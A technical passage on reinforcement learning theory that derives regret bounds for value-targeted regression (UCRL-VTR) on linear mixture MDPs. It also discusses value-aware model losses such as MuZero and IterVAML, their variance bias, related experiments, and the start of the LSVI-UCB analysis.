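If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the process behaves as if it drew one of the base models at random before each transition. Ayoub and colleagues give the example of a network of queues with unknown arrival and processing rates, whose transition probabilities over a short interval are nearly linear in those rates. Another example is Yang and Wang's (2019) model, $P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top M\psi(s')$, with known features $\phi$ and $\psi$ and an unknown matrix $M$. Each entry of $M$ is a weight, so $d$ is the number of entries.

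The definition also allows base models that are not probability distributions. Any tabular process is therefore a linear mixture, with one base model for each triple $(s,a,s')$ that equals 1 on that triple and 0 elsewhere. The weights are the transition probabilities, and $d=S^2A$. The linear structure is only useful when $d$ is much smaller than $S^2A$.

For a linear mixture, the predicted value of the next state is linear in the weights:

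$$\big\langle P_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a),V\big\rangle=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_j(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]=x^\top\theta,\qquad x_j=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_j(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')].$$

The fit is an ordinary linear regression whose features are the expected next values under each base model. Suppose one base model gives an action a 90% chance of success and another gives it 20%, and success leads to a state worth 10 and failure to a state worth 0. The features are then 9 and 2, and if the true weights are one half each, the target has mean 5.5.

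The features depend on the value function, so the same state and action can have different features in different episodes, but the true weight vector $\theta^\star$ does not change.

Let $x_{h,i}$ be the feature vector at step $h$ of episode $i$, computed with $V_{h+1,i}$. The linear version of the algorithm uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the squared error and has the solution

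$$\hat\theta_k=M_k^{-1}\sum_{i<k}\sum_hx_{h,i}\,y_{h,i},\qquad M_k=\lambda I+\sum_{i<k}\sum_hx_{h,i}x_{h,i}^\top .$$

The confidence set is an ellipsoid, $B_k=\{\theta:\|\theta-\hat\theta_k\|_{M_k}\le w_k\}$, where $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top Mv}$. It is narrow in directions where the learner has seen many large features and wide in the others.

The linear version also plans differently. It does not look for a single best model, and instead takes the most favourable $\theta$ in the ellipsoid separately at each state and action. This maximum has a closed form:

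$$Q_{h,k}(s,a)=r(s,a)+x^\top\hat\theta_k+w_k\,\|x\|_{M_k^{-1}},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and $H$, with $x$ computed from $V_{h+1,k}$. The last term is an exploration bonus, which is large where the data say little about the value of the next state. If $\theta^\star$ is in the ellipsoid, each $Q_{h,k}$ is at least $Q_h^\star$, by induction from the last step backwards.

### Targets fixed before the episode

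The noise in a target is its deviation from the true expected value,

$$\eta_{h,k}=V_{h+1,k}(s_{h+1}^k)-\big\langle P(\cdot\mid s_h^k,a_h^k),V_{h+1,k}\big\rangle .$$

The learner computes $V_{h+1,k}$ from earlier episodes alone, so once it has reached $s_h^k$ and chosen $a_h^k$, only the next state in this expression is still random. Given the past, the noise therefore has mean zero, which makes it a martingale difference. It also lies in an interval of length $H$, so its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation $H/2$.

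UCRL-VTR does not need to recompute its old regression targets. A target from episode 3 and a target from episode 3,000 use different value functions, but each has its own features and is a noisy measurement of the same $\theta^\star$. The linear algorithm of Jin, Wang and colleagues, which fits a value function, relabels all its old transitions in every episode using its newest value function, which depends on those same transitions. It must relabel them because it estimates $\mathcal{T}V$ for the current $V$, and the old labels were computed from other value functions.

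To find the width $w_k$, number all the steps of all the episodes consecutively, write $M_t$ for the matrix after $t$ of them, and let $S_t=\sum_{i\le t}x_i\eta_i$ be the accumulated noise. Substituting $y_i=x_i^\top\theta^\star+\eta_i$ into the ridge solution gives $\hat\theta-\theta^\star=M_t^{-1}(S_t-\lambda\theta^\star)$, and hence

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{M_t}\le\|S_t\|_{M_t^{-1}}+\sqrt\lambda\,\|\theta^\star\|_2 .$$

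The first term needs a bound that holds in all directions and at all times. An inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) provides one. Fix a direction $u$ and write $\sigma=H/2$. The quantity

$$\exp\Big(\tfrac1\sigma u^\top S_t-\tfrac12u^\top(M_t-\lambda I)u\Big)$$

starts at 1, and its conditional expectation one step ahead is never above its current value. Averaging over directions $u$, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance $I/\lambda$, preserves both properties, and the average has a closed form:

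$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^d}{\det M_t}}\;\exp\Big(\frac{\|S_t\|^2_{M_t^{-1}}}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

A non-negative process of this kind exceeds $1/\delta$ at any time whatsoever with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$ at once,

$$\|S_t\|_{M_t^{-1}}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)+\log\frac{\det M_t}{\lambda^d}} .$$

The inequality is "self-normalised" because it measures the noise against the matrix that the same features generate.

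If the base models are probability distributions, each feature is at most $H$. With $\lambda=H^2d$, the choice of Ayoub and colleagues, and $n=KH$ steps in total, the logarithm of the determinant ratio is at most $d\log(1+n/d)$. A sufficient width is therefore

$$w=\frac H2\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)+d\log(1+n/d)}+H\sqrt d\,\|\theta^\star\|_2,$$

which is of order $H\sqrt d$ up to logarithms. No term counts the value functions that the learner might have used as targets. They can be as complicated as they like, provided that the learner settles on each one before it sees the data that the function will label.

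If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, then $\|\theta^\star\|_2\le1$. With this bound and $d=10$, $H=20$, ten million episodes and $\delta=0.01$, the first term is about 133 and the second about 63, so the width is about 196.

### Summing the bonuses

By the decomposition for optimistic learners, the regret is at most the sum of the overestimates $Q_{h,k}-\mathcal{T}_hQ_{h+1,k}$ along the learner's path, plus mean-zero noise of order $\sqrt{H^3K}$. Each overestimate comprises the error of $x^\top\hat\theta_k$, which is at most $w\|x\|_{M_k^{-1}}$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the bonus, which is the same amount again. Hence, up to the noise,

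$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\le2w\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|x_{h,k}\|_{M_k^{-1}} .$$

The elliptical potential lemma bounds such a sum. Suppose for the moment that the learner updates the matrix after every step, so that $M_{t+1}=M_t+x_tx_t^\top$, with $M_t$ now standing for the matrix just before step $t$. Then

$$\det M_{t+1}=\det M_t\,\big(1+\|x_t\|^2_{M_t^{-1}}\big).$$

The volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to $w^d/\sqrt{\det M_t}$. Whenever the learner meets a feature vector about which it is uncertain, the determinant grows by a sizeable factor. But over $n$ steps the determinant can't grow by more than a factor of $(1+n/d)^d$, so this cannot happen often. Taking logarithms, and using $u\le2\log(1+u)$ for $u$ between 0 and 1, gives

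$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\|x_t\|^2_{M_t^{-1}}\le2d\log(1+n/d).$$

With $\lambda=H^2d$, no term on the left exceeds 1. In the example, $n$ is 200 million and the right-hand side is about 336. Each step with $\|x_t\|^2_{M_t^{-1}}\ge0.1$ multiplies the determinant by at least 1.1, so by the lemma's argument, at most 1,763 of the 200 million steps can meet this condition.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the norms themselves is at most $\sqrt{n\cdot2d\log(1+n/d)}$, which is of order $\sqrt{dHK}$. Multiplying by the width, of order $H\sqrt d$, gives

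$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\lesssim H\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{dHK}=d\sqrt{H^3K}.$$

One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the size of the confidence set and the other from the number of directions the learner has to explore.

The real algorithm updates the matrix only between episodes, so the bonuses do not shrink within an episode. The appendix of Ayoub and colleagues handles this with an inequality that introduces an extra $\sqrt H$. A familiar argument from linear bandits, the one-step version of the problem, avoids the extra $\sqrt H$. If the determinant at most doubles during an episode, then every squared norm computed with the old matrix is at most twice its value under the current one, and the sum of norms grows by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$. The determinant can more than double in at most $d\log_2(1+n/d)$ episodes. Each of these adds at most $H^2$ to the sum of overestimates, because clipping keeps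 every overestimate below $H$. Their total contribution therefore depends on $K$ only through a logarithm.

In the example there are at most 243 such episodes. With all constants included, the bound on average regret is about 14.5 per episode, while the most any policy could earn is 20. The bound is informative only once it falls below 20, which takes about five million episodes. The argument establishes how regret grows with $d$, $H$ and $K$, but it is much too loose to predict how fast a learner with ten base models would improve.

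The growth rate is still a large gain over tabular learning. In the earlier example with 50 yes-or-no variables, two actions and ten steps, the tabular lower bound implied about $2\times10^{18}$ episodes for an average regret of 1. If the transitions at each step are a mixture of ten known base models, the corresponding upper bound, without constants and logarithmic factors, is about a million episodes.

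### Which power of the horizon

Ayoub and colleagues give the regret as $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ in their abstract but as $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ in Corollary 2. Since $T=KH$, the first is $dH^2\sqrt K$ and the second is $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$, so the first is larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Their June 2020 preprint already contained both rates, and the discrepancy remains in the conference version.

The smaller rate is correct for the problem they study, in which all steps of an episode share the same transition probabilities. The larger rate applies when the probabilities depend on the step. A footnote in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) gives the rate for shared transitions as $dH\sqrt T = d\sqrt{H^3K}$ and adds a factor of $\sqrt H$ for step-dependent ones.

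The extra factor arises because step-dependent transitions split the data among $H$ separate weight vectors, each estimated from one observation per episode. The width is still of order $H\sqrt d$, so the bonuses at a single step sum to order $H\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{dK}=dH\sqrt K$, and adding up $H$ steps gives $dH^2\sqrt K$. With shared transitions, all $KH$ observations go into one regression, and summing over steps contributes a factor of $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$.

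| Transition probabilities | Regret in episodes | Regret in steps | For $d=10$, $H=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared across steps | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ | $dH\sqrt T$ | $894\sqrt K$ |
| Different at each step | $dH^2\sqrt K$ | $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ | $4000\sqrt K$ |

Ignoring constants and logarithms, an average regret of 1 per episode takes 800,000 episodes at the first rate and 16 million at the second.

The abstract's rate holds for shared transitions but is looser than necessary. It matches the rate the appendix proves for the linear version, where the frozen matrix adds the extra factor of $\sqrt H$. Corollary 2 relies on the paper's theorem for general model classes, whose proof treats the confidence set as if it already included data from the current episode. For linear mixtures, the doubling argument fills this gap in the proof without changing the rate.

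Later papers mostly repeat the larger rate, $d\sqrt{H^3T}$. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) adapts the algorithm to step-dependent transitions, for which this rate is correct. *Towards Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Ayoub, 2021) gives it in the introduction. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (Long, Li and Wu, 2026) quotes $\sqrt{d^2H^4K}$, which is the same rate in terms of the number of episodes $K$.

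### The first lower bound

Ayoub and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of order at least $H\sqrt{dK}$ on some linear mixture model with shared transitions. The proof uses a known lower bound of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ for tabular processes. A process with two states and $d/4$ actions has $2\cdot\frac d4\cdot2=d$ triples $(s,a,s')$, so it can be written as a linear mixture with one base model for each triple. Here $SA=d/2$, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{HdT}=H\sqrt{dK}$ up to a constant.

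For $d=10$ and $H=20$, the lower bound is $63\sqrt K$ and the upper bound is $894\sqrt K$. They differ by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$, or about 14, which corresponds to a factor of 200 in the number of episodes. The paper describes the two bounds as close and leaves open which of them is loose. The borrowed construction is a fairly easy member of the class, since a learner can estimate the transitions of each state and action separately. Linear bandits with actions on a sphere have a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$, which is some evidence that the factor $d$ in the upper bound is necessary. Zhou and colleagues later proved a lower bound of $dH\sqrt T$ for step-dependent transitions. In that setting the linear dependence on $d$ is unavoidable, and UCRL-VTR is at most a factor of $\sqrt H$ from optimal. Their algorithm, UCRL-VTR$^+$, removes this factor when $d$ and $T$ are large enough.

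Value targets discard information, since the learner records the value of the next state but not which state it was. The worst-case regret bounds don't show any resulting loss in efficiency. Yang and Wang's algorithm for the model $\phi^\top M\psi$ estimates $M$ from features of the observed next states, and with $d$ features on each side its regret is of order $H^2d^2\sqrt T$ in general. UCRL-VTR has regret of order $d^2H\sqrt T$ on the same problem, because $M$ has $d^2$ entries. Comparing two upper bounds can't settle whether the discarded information matters, as Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't show how the algorithms compare in particular environments.

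All these rates are for the worst case. He and colleagues show that UCRL-VTR does much better in the long run if every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least some fixed amount, $\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$. Its regret is then of order

$$\frac{d^2H^5}{\mathrm{gap}_{\min}}\log^3T,$$

with further logarithms omitted. The learner does not need to know the gap, but the long run is very long. With $d=10$, $H=20$ and a gap of 0.1, and leaving out the logarithms, this bound is $3.2\times10^9$. It is smaller than $dH^2\sqrt K$ only after about $6\times10^{11}$ episodes.

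### What the method requires

The learner needs the base models in advance, and each must fully describe how the environment might behave at every state and action. Only the $d$ weights may be unknown. This assumption is reasonable for a queueing network, whose structure an engineer knows, but hard to satisfy for a robot that relies on camera images.

The learner must also be able to compute the features, each of which is an average of the current value function over all possible next states. Because the value function has no short formula, evaluating $V_{h+1,k}$ at one state requires the features there, which require $V_{h+2,k}$ at other states, and so on to the end of the episode. If the learner estimated each average from 100 sampled next states and could not reuse any of them, looking ten steps ahead would take $100^{10}=10^{20}$ evaluations.

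Zhou and colleagues describe a special case in which the cost is manageable. Suppose that each base model is a product, $P_j(s'\mid s,a)=\mu_j(s,a)\,\psi_j(s')$. Then

$$x_j=\mu_j(s,a)\sum_{s'}\psi_j(s')V(s'),$$

and the sum is the same for every state and action. The learner computes $d$ sums per step and reuses them everywhere. If it can obtain these sums from the values of $V$ at a number of states polynomial in $d$, the total computing time is polynomial in $d$ and proportional to the number of actions and to $T$.

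Optimistic planning is a separate obstacle, because the original form of UCRL-VTR searches the confidence set for the model with the highest optimal return, which is intractable in general. Even for a linear mixture and a fixed policy, the return is a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree up to $H-1$, since the probability of a trajectory is a product of one transition probability per step. Such a polynomial can have many local maxima. The bonus version avoids this search by letting $\theta$ vary across states and actions. It may therefore plan with a combination of transitions that no single model in the class allows, but the regret analysis does not require a single model to have generated the plan. However, the bonus has no closed form for a general model class.

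Finally, the true model has to be in the class. Ayoub and colleagues extend their theorem to the case where some model in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, in total variation, at every state and action. The learner enlarges $\beta_k$ by $8H^3k\varepsilon^2$ so that this nearby model stays in the confidence set, and the regret bound gains a term $H^2K\varepsilon$. The enlarged $\beta_K$ also increases the bound's term $4\sqrt{d\beta_KK(H-1)}$ by an amount of order $\sqrt d\,H^2K\varepsilon$. With $d=10$, $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the added term is 0.4 per episode, while the increase in the square-root term can reach about 14 per episode. More episodes do not reduce either amount. A model class that is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point can therefore remove most of the guarantee, although the bound does not imply that a learner would actually lose that much.

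## Experiments on value-targeted models

Ayoub and colleagues also ran UCRL-VTR on two small tabular problems, where they could separate the effect of its value targets from that of its optimism. They fitted transition models either by counting how often each next state occurred or by value-targeted regression, and combined each method with both optimistic and $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. An $\epsilon$-greedy learner picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action that looks best under the fitted model. The optimistic learner that uses counts is essentially the older UCRL algorithm.

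Tuning $\epsilon$ on each problem favoured the $\epsilon$-greedy learners. The results are averages over 30 runs for these learners and 10 for the optimistic ones.

### RiverSwim and WideTree

RiverSwim is a chain of states with a small reward at the left end, where the learner starts, and a large one at the right end. Swimming left always works, but swimming right, against the current, often leaves the learner in place and occasionally carries it back. The experiments used 3, 4 and 5 states, a horizon of four times the number of states, $\epsilon=0.01$ and about 100,000 episodes. An optimal policy receives a total reward of between 5.6 and 5.72 per episode.

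Optimism with value targets had by far the lowest regret. For the other three learners, 100,000 episodes were barely enough to find a good policy. In the five-state environment, which has ten state-action pairs, that is two million steps.

Without optimism, the ranking reversed and value-targeted regression did worse than counting. The experiments don't isolate the cause, but the form of the regression suggests one. An unrewarded state starts with value 0 in the $\epsilon$-greedy learner's plan, so the feature for moving into it is also 0, and the regression gains no information about the probability of that move. Because the algorithm never recomputes old targets, this experience remains uninformative even after the state's value rises. Counting records the move whatever the state's value, and an optimistic learner gives unexplored states high values from the start.

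The authors designed WideTree, a two-step environment, to favour value targets. The learner first moves to one of two middle states, then to one of many leaves. Every leaf below one middle state gives a reward of 1 and every leaf below the other gives 0, so only the first choice matters.

UCRL-VTR quickly learned the right choice, although its model of the transitions to the leaves was as poor as that of the $\epsilon$-greedy learner with value targets. All leaves below a middle state have the same value, so value targets can't distinguish them. The optimistic learner with counts was the slowest because it kept exploring. Its bonus for a state and action shrinks only with visits to that pair, even if what happens there can't affect the reward.

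The $\epsilon$-greedy learners did equally badly with both targets. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and two possible first moves, they choose the wrong one at least 5% of the time, however good their model is. The evidence that value targets need optimism therefore comes only from RiverSwim.

Another optimistic learner fitted both models and used whichever had the smaller bonus at each state and action. On RiverSwim it nearly always chose the value-targeted model, and its regret was almost identical to UCRL-VTR's. Ayoub later called all of these "small-scale, synthetic experiments", and still thought some other combination of the two targets would quite probably beat value targets alone.

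### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, a game-playing program that Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2019, trains a model on value targets at a much larger scale. It encodes an observation as a vector, the latent state, and a neural network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Other networks read off a reward $\hat r$, a value $\hat v$ and a distribution over actions $\hat\pi$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version of the loss. For a model run forward $m$ steps along recorded actions, it is in essence

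$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\Big[(\hat v_j-v_j)^2+\mathrm{CE}(\pi_j,\hat\pi_j)\Big]+\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat r_j-r_j)^2 .$$

Here $r_j$ is the observed reward, and $v_j$ is the sum of the rewards from the next few real steps and a value estimate for the state after them. The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ measures how far $\hat\pi_j$ is from $\pi_j$, the action probabilities computed by a tree search. No term compares a latent state with an observation.

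MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules, and it reached the state of the art on Atari games. It does not use optimistic exploration. Ayoub and colleagues see no conflict between MuZero's success and their RiverSwim result, since only some environments require deliberate exploration.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the idea behind this loss to value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017. Their loss is the model's largest error in predicting the expected next value, over a whole class of value functions. Farahmand's iterative version of 2018, IterVAML, replaces the class with the learner's current estimate $V$:

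$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]\big)^2 .$$

A model with zero loss gives the same Bellman update of $V$ as the real environment. Grimm and colleagues (2020) call two models value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and value function in those sets. As the sets grow, fewer models are equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. In WideTree, models that differ only in the probabilities of the leaves are equivalent for any value function that gives those leaves equal values. A later variant, proper value equivalence, requires agreement only on the policies' own value functions.

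### A bias towards low variance

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, analyse these losses as one family. The model runs for $m$ steps and reaches $\hat s_m$, while the real environment reaches $s_m$ under the same policy. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{m,b}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(V(\hat s_m)-\sum_{i=0}^{b-1}\gamma^i r_{m+i}-\gamma^bV_{\mathrm{tar}}(s_{m+b})\Big)^2\Big],$$

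where $V_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is a frozen copy of the value function and $r_{m+i}$ are real rewards. With $b=0$ this is IterVAML with a single sample from the model. With $m$ and $b$ both at least 1 it is the value part of MuZero's loss, and with $m=0$ it is ordinary temporal-difference learning, which involves no model.

The trouble comes from drawing $\hat s_m$ at random. For $m=1$, $b=0$ and $V_{\mathrm{tar}}=V$, the expected loss is

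$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[V]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V)+\mathrm{Var}_{P}(V).$$

The first term is the IterVAML loss, and the last is the same for every model. The middle term penalises randomness in the model. This resembles the double-sampling problem, except that the unwanted variance comes from the model.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, heads is worth 1 and tails 0, and the model is a probability $p$ of heads. The sampled loss is the probability that the model's flip and the real flip differ, which is $0.3p+0.7(1-p)=0.7-0.4p$. This is smallest at $p=1$, so even with unlimited data, minimizing the loss selects a model that always predicts heads instead of the true model, $p=0.7$.

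Voelcker and colleagues call a loss uncalibrated if it can select a wrong function even when the function class contains a correct one, and they prove that the sampled losses are uncalibrated for stochastic models. Averaging $V$ over $n$ samples from the model divides the unwanted variance by $n$. For the coin, averaging four samples moves the minimum closer to the correct value of 0.7, but only to about 0.77.

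Unlike the environment, the model can supply as many next states as the learner wants, so the learner can estimate the variance and subtract it. An unbiased correction is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(V(\hat s_i)-\bar V\big)^2,\qquad \bar V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}V(\hat s_i),$$

which needs at least two samples. The formula in the paper's main text has $1/n$ in place of $1/(n(n-1))$, which is right only for $n=2$. With four samples it would subtract three times too much and favour models that are too random. The proof in the appendix subtracts the right amount.

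None of this contradicts the regret theorem for UCRL-VTR. The algorithm's regression compares the observed value $V(s')$ with the exact expectation of $V$ under the candidate model, so the model's variance does not affect the loss. For the coin, the expected loss is $(p-0.7)^2+0.21$, which is smallest at the true probability. An average over model samples equals the exact expectation only in the limit of infinitely many samples. With 100 samples and no correction, the minimum for the coin would be at 0.702.

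MuZero's model is deterministic, so it has no variance to penalise. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can predict the expected next value exactly, even in a random environment, if the state space is compact and connected, the encoding is one-to-one, and the encoding, transitions and value function are all continuous. By the intermediate value theorem, some state then has exactly the average value, and the model can predict that state. The coin has no outcome worth 0.7, so it doesn't satisfy the conditions. Their result covers a single step and shows only that such a model exists, not that training will find it.

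### When the same loss trains the values

MuZero uses its loss to train the value function along with the model, and this causes a separate bias that remains even if the model is perfect. Suppose the model of the coin is exactly right. The loss moves $V(\hat s)$, the value of the model's outcome, towards a target computed from the real outcome. The model's flip and the real flip are independent, so the real coin shows heads 70% of the time whichever side the model shows, and the average target is 0.7 in both cases. The value function that minimises the loss therefore gives both outcomes 0.7, although the true values are 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

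The average over outcomes is correct, but planning requires distinguishing better outcomes from worse ones. Subtracting the model's variance doesn't guarantee correct values for individual states. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the values with an ordinary temporal-difference loss, where prediction and target belong to the same state.

| Loss | $m$ | $b$ | Can train | Bias with a stochastic model |
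|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterVAML, sampled | at least 1 | 0 | model | low variance, correctable |
| MuZero | at least 1 | at least 1 | model and values | low variance, and averaged values |
| Temporal difference | 0 | at least 1 | values | none |

The experiments measured these effects on Garnet problems, which are randomly generated finite processes. Each problem had 50 states with 10 possible successors per state, and the task was only to estimate the values of a fixed policy with known rewards. Each setting included 1,000 problems. The experiments varied the randomness of the transitions and restricted the model's rank so that it could not represent every transition matrix. When the transitions were nearly deterministic, correcting the IterVAML loss made no difference. With more randomness, the corrected loss reliably had the lowest value error. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss failed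 even in deterministic problems, because its bias depends on the model's randomness and the models start out highly random.

The second set of experiments used seven simulated control tasks, three with a humanoid body and four with a dog, and 20 or 30 random seeds (the text and the figure captions give different numbers). With a stochastic model, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks. The correction made less difference with the IterVAML loss and on the dog tasks. IterVAML did better than the MuZero-style loss overall. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic, but a deterministic model with the IterVAML loss did best on the humanoid tasks.

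These results support the advice to train values separately more than they support the variance correction. With the IterVAML loss, the correction made the model more random, as the theory predicts, but did not noticeably improve value prediction. With the MuZero-style loss, the model's randomness hardly changed, and the authors conjecture that the gain came from better training of the value function.

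All the main runs also had an auxiliary loss that trained the model to predict the next latent state. The humanoid agents failed completely without this loss, and they also failed when it was used without the value-aware loss. Voelcker and colleagues explain that auxiliary losses let a model learn useful transitions while the value function is still poor.

### Tests from 2026

Researchers in 2026 disagree about whether a model should also predict states. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, argue that it should when the learner simulates several steps from a fixed dataset. A value-aware loss doesn't penalize a predicted state that has the right value, even if it is nothing like the state the real environment would have reached. The policy then picks its next action at that predicted state, so errors can compound. Their method,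 ROMI, trains the model to predict recorded next states and uses a value-aware loss to weight each transition. On two standard collections of datasets, it clearly outperformed RAMBO, the earlier method it was meant to improve. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting states, because ROMI also replaces RAMBO's way of making the model pessimistic.

Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, tested which kind of model error correlates with poor planning. The experiment compared five published versions of TD-MPC2, ranging from 1 million to 317 million parameters, on one task, making a simulated cheetah run. TD-MPC2 is a control system that trains its model on rewards, values and latent states. The rank correlation with the return was $-0.90$ for the error in the model's five-step predictions, measured mostly on latent states, but only $-0.30$ for the reward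 error and $-0.10$ for the Bellman error.

Five models on one task are weak evidence. The largest model had by far the largest Bellman error, 6.73 against at most 2.78 for the others, and its return collapsed to 0.9, so the value-based measure correctly identified the one clear failure. Vakalis also reports that scaling the reward and value errors by the spread of their targets ranks the models in the same order as their returns. The result therefore gives more reason to be cautious about unscaled error measures than to reject value targets.

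The strongest result in favour of pure value prediction comes from *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026). The system learns from recorded trajectories to reach any given goal, and value prediction is the only training signal for its latent model. On 17 datasets with state observations, its average success rate was 63.2%, against 32.9% for the strongest baseline without a hierarchical policy. On 13 datasets with images, it was 37.6% against 27.5%. VPFlow also has a new planner, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the value targets. In a more direct test, adding a state-prediction loss made the latent predictions far more accurate but lowered the success rate.

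This looks like the opposite of what Voelcker and colleagues found on the humanoid tasks, but the targets differ. VPFlow doesn't use its own value estimates as labels. If a recorded trajectory reaches the goal $d$ steps after some state, and each step before the goal costs 1, the label for that state is

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma},$$

which is known before training starts and never changes. The humanoid agents' labels came from a value function that was still being learned and was uninformative at first, as in RiverSwim without optimism. State prediction may be useful mainly while the value targets are poor, although no experiment has yet varied the quality of the targets and kept everything else the same.

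## Union bounds when the targets depend on the data

The regret bound for UCRL-VTR relies on targets that the learner fixes before it sees the data they label. LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), the linear algorithm of Jin and colleagues, relabels its old transitions in every episode, so its labels depend on the data through both the observed next states and the function that assigns values to them. Its analysis handles this dependence with a union bound over every value function the algorithm could produce.

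### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear in $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$:

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s'),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h .$$

The learner does not know the vector $\theta_h$ or the $d$ measures that make up $\mu_h$, each of which assigns a number to every possible next state. If the features are non-negative and sum to one, and the measures are probability distributions, the next state can be generated by picking one of the $d$ distributions with probabilities $\phi(s,a)$ and sampling from it. The learner knows these probabilities but not the distributions.

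Every tabular process is a linear MDP with $d=SA$, since each state-action pair can have a feature of its own. With more states than features, the measures still have at least one free parameter for every next state, but the learner doesn't need to estimate them. For any function $V$ of the next state,

$$r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]=\phi(s,a)^\top w_V,\qquad w_V=\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s').$$

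The Bellman operator therefore turns every value function $V$, however complicated, into a linear function of $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ coefficients, $w_V$. Jin and colleagues scale the problem so that $\|\phi(s,a)\|\le1$, and $\|w_V\|\le(1+H)\sqrt d$ when $V$ takes values between 0 and $H$.

### One episode of LSVI-UCB

At the start of episode $k$, the learner sets $V_{H+1}=0$ and works backwards through the steps $h=H,\dots,1$.

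1. It labels the transition from each earlier episode $\tau$ with $r_h^\tau+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau)$, using the value function it has just computed for step $h+1$.
2. It fits the labels by ridge regression with $\lambda=1$, which gives
$$\hat w_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_h^\tau\big(r_h^\tau+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau)\big),\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_h^\tau(\phi_h^\tau)^\top,$$
where $\phi_h^\tau$ is the feature vector at step $h$ of episode $\tau$.
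3. It adds a bonus and clips the result:
$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat w_h+\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},\,H\Big\},\qquad V_h(s)=\max_aQ_h(s,a).$$

It then plays the episode greedily. To keep the constants simple, we assume it also replaces negative values with 0, so $V_h$ always lies between 0 and $H$.

One can read $m=1/\|\phi\|^2_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ as the effective number of observations in the direction $\phi$, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt m$. In the tabular case, $m$ is one plus the number of visits to the state-action pair.

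The algorithm evaluates $V_{h+1}$ only at next states it has observed, whereas UCRL-VTR averages over all possible next states. Its running time is of order $d^2AKT$ and its memory is of order $d^2H+dAT$, neither of which depends on the number of states.

### Where the fixed-target argument fails

Substituting $r_h^\tau+V(s_{h+1}^\tau)=(\phi_h^\tau)^\top w_V+\eta_\tau(V)$ into the ridge solution gives the regression error

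$$\phi^\top(\hat w_h-w_V)=\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\big(S(V)-w_V\big),\qquad S(V)=\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_h^\tau\,\eta_\tau(V),$$

where the noise is

$$\eta_\tau(V)=V(s_{h+1}^\tau)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)}[V(s')].$$

If $V$ were fixed in advance, each $\eta_\tau(V)$ would have mean zero given the past, and the self-normalised inequality from the analysis of UCRL-VTR would bound $S(V)$. But here $V=V_{h+1}$, which the learner computed from all earlier episodes. The state $s_{h+1}^\tau$ affected the regression and the bonus at step $h+1$, and therefore the function whose value at that state is used as the regression target.

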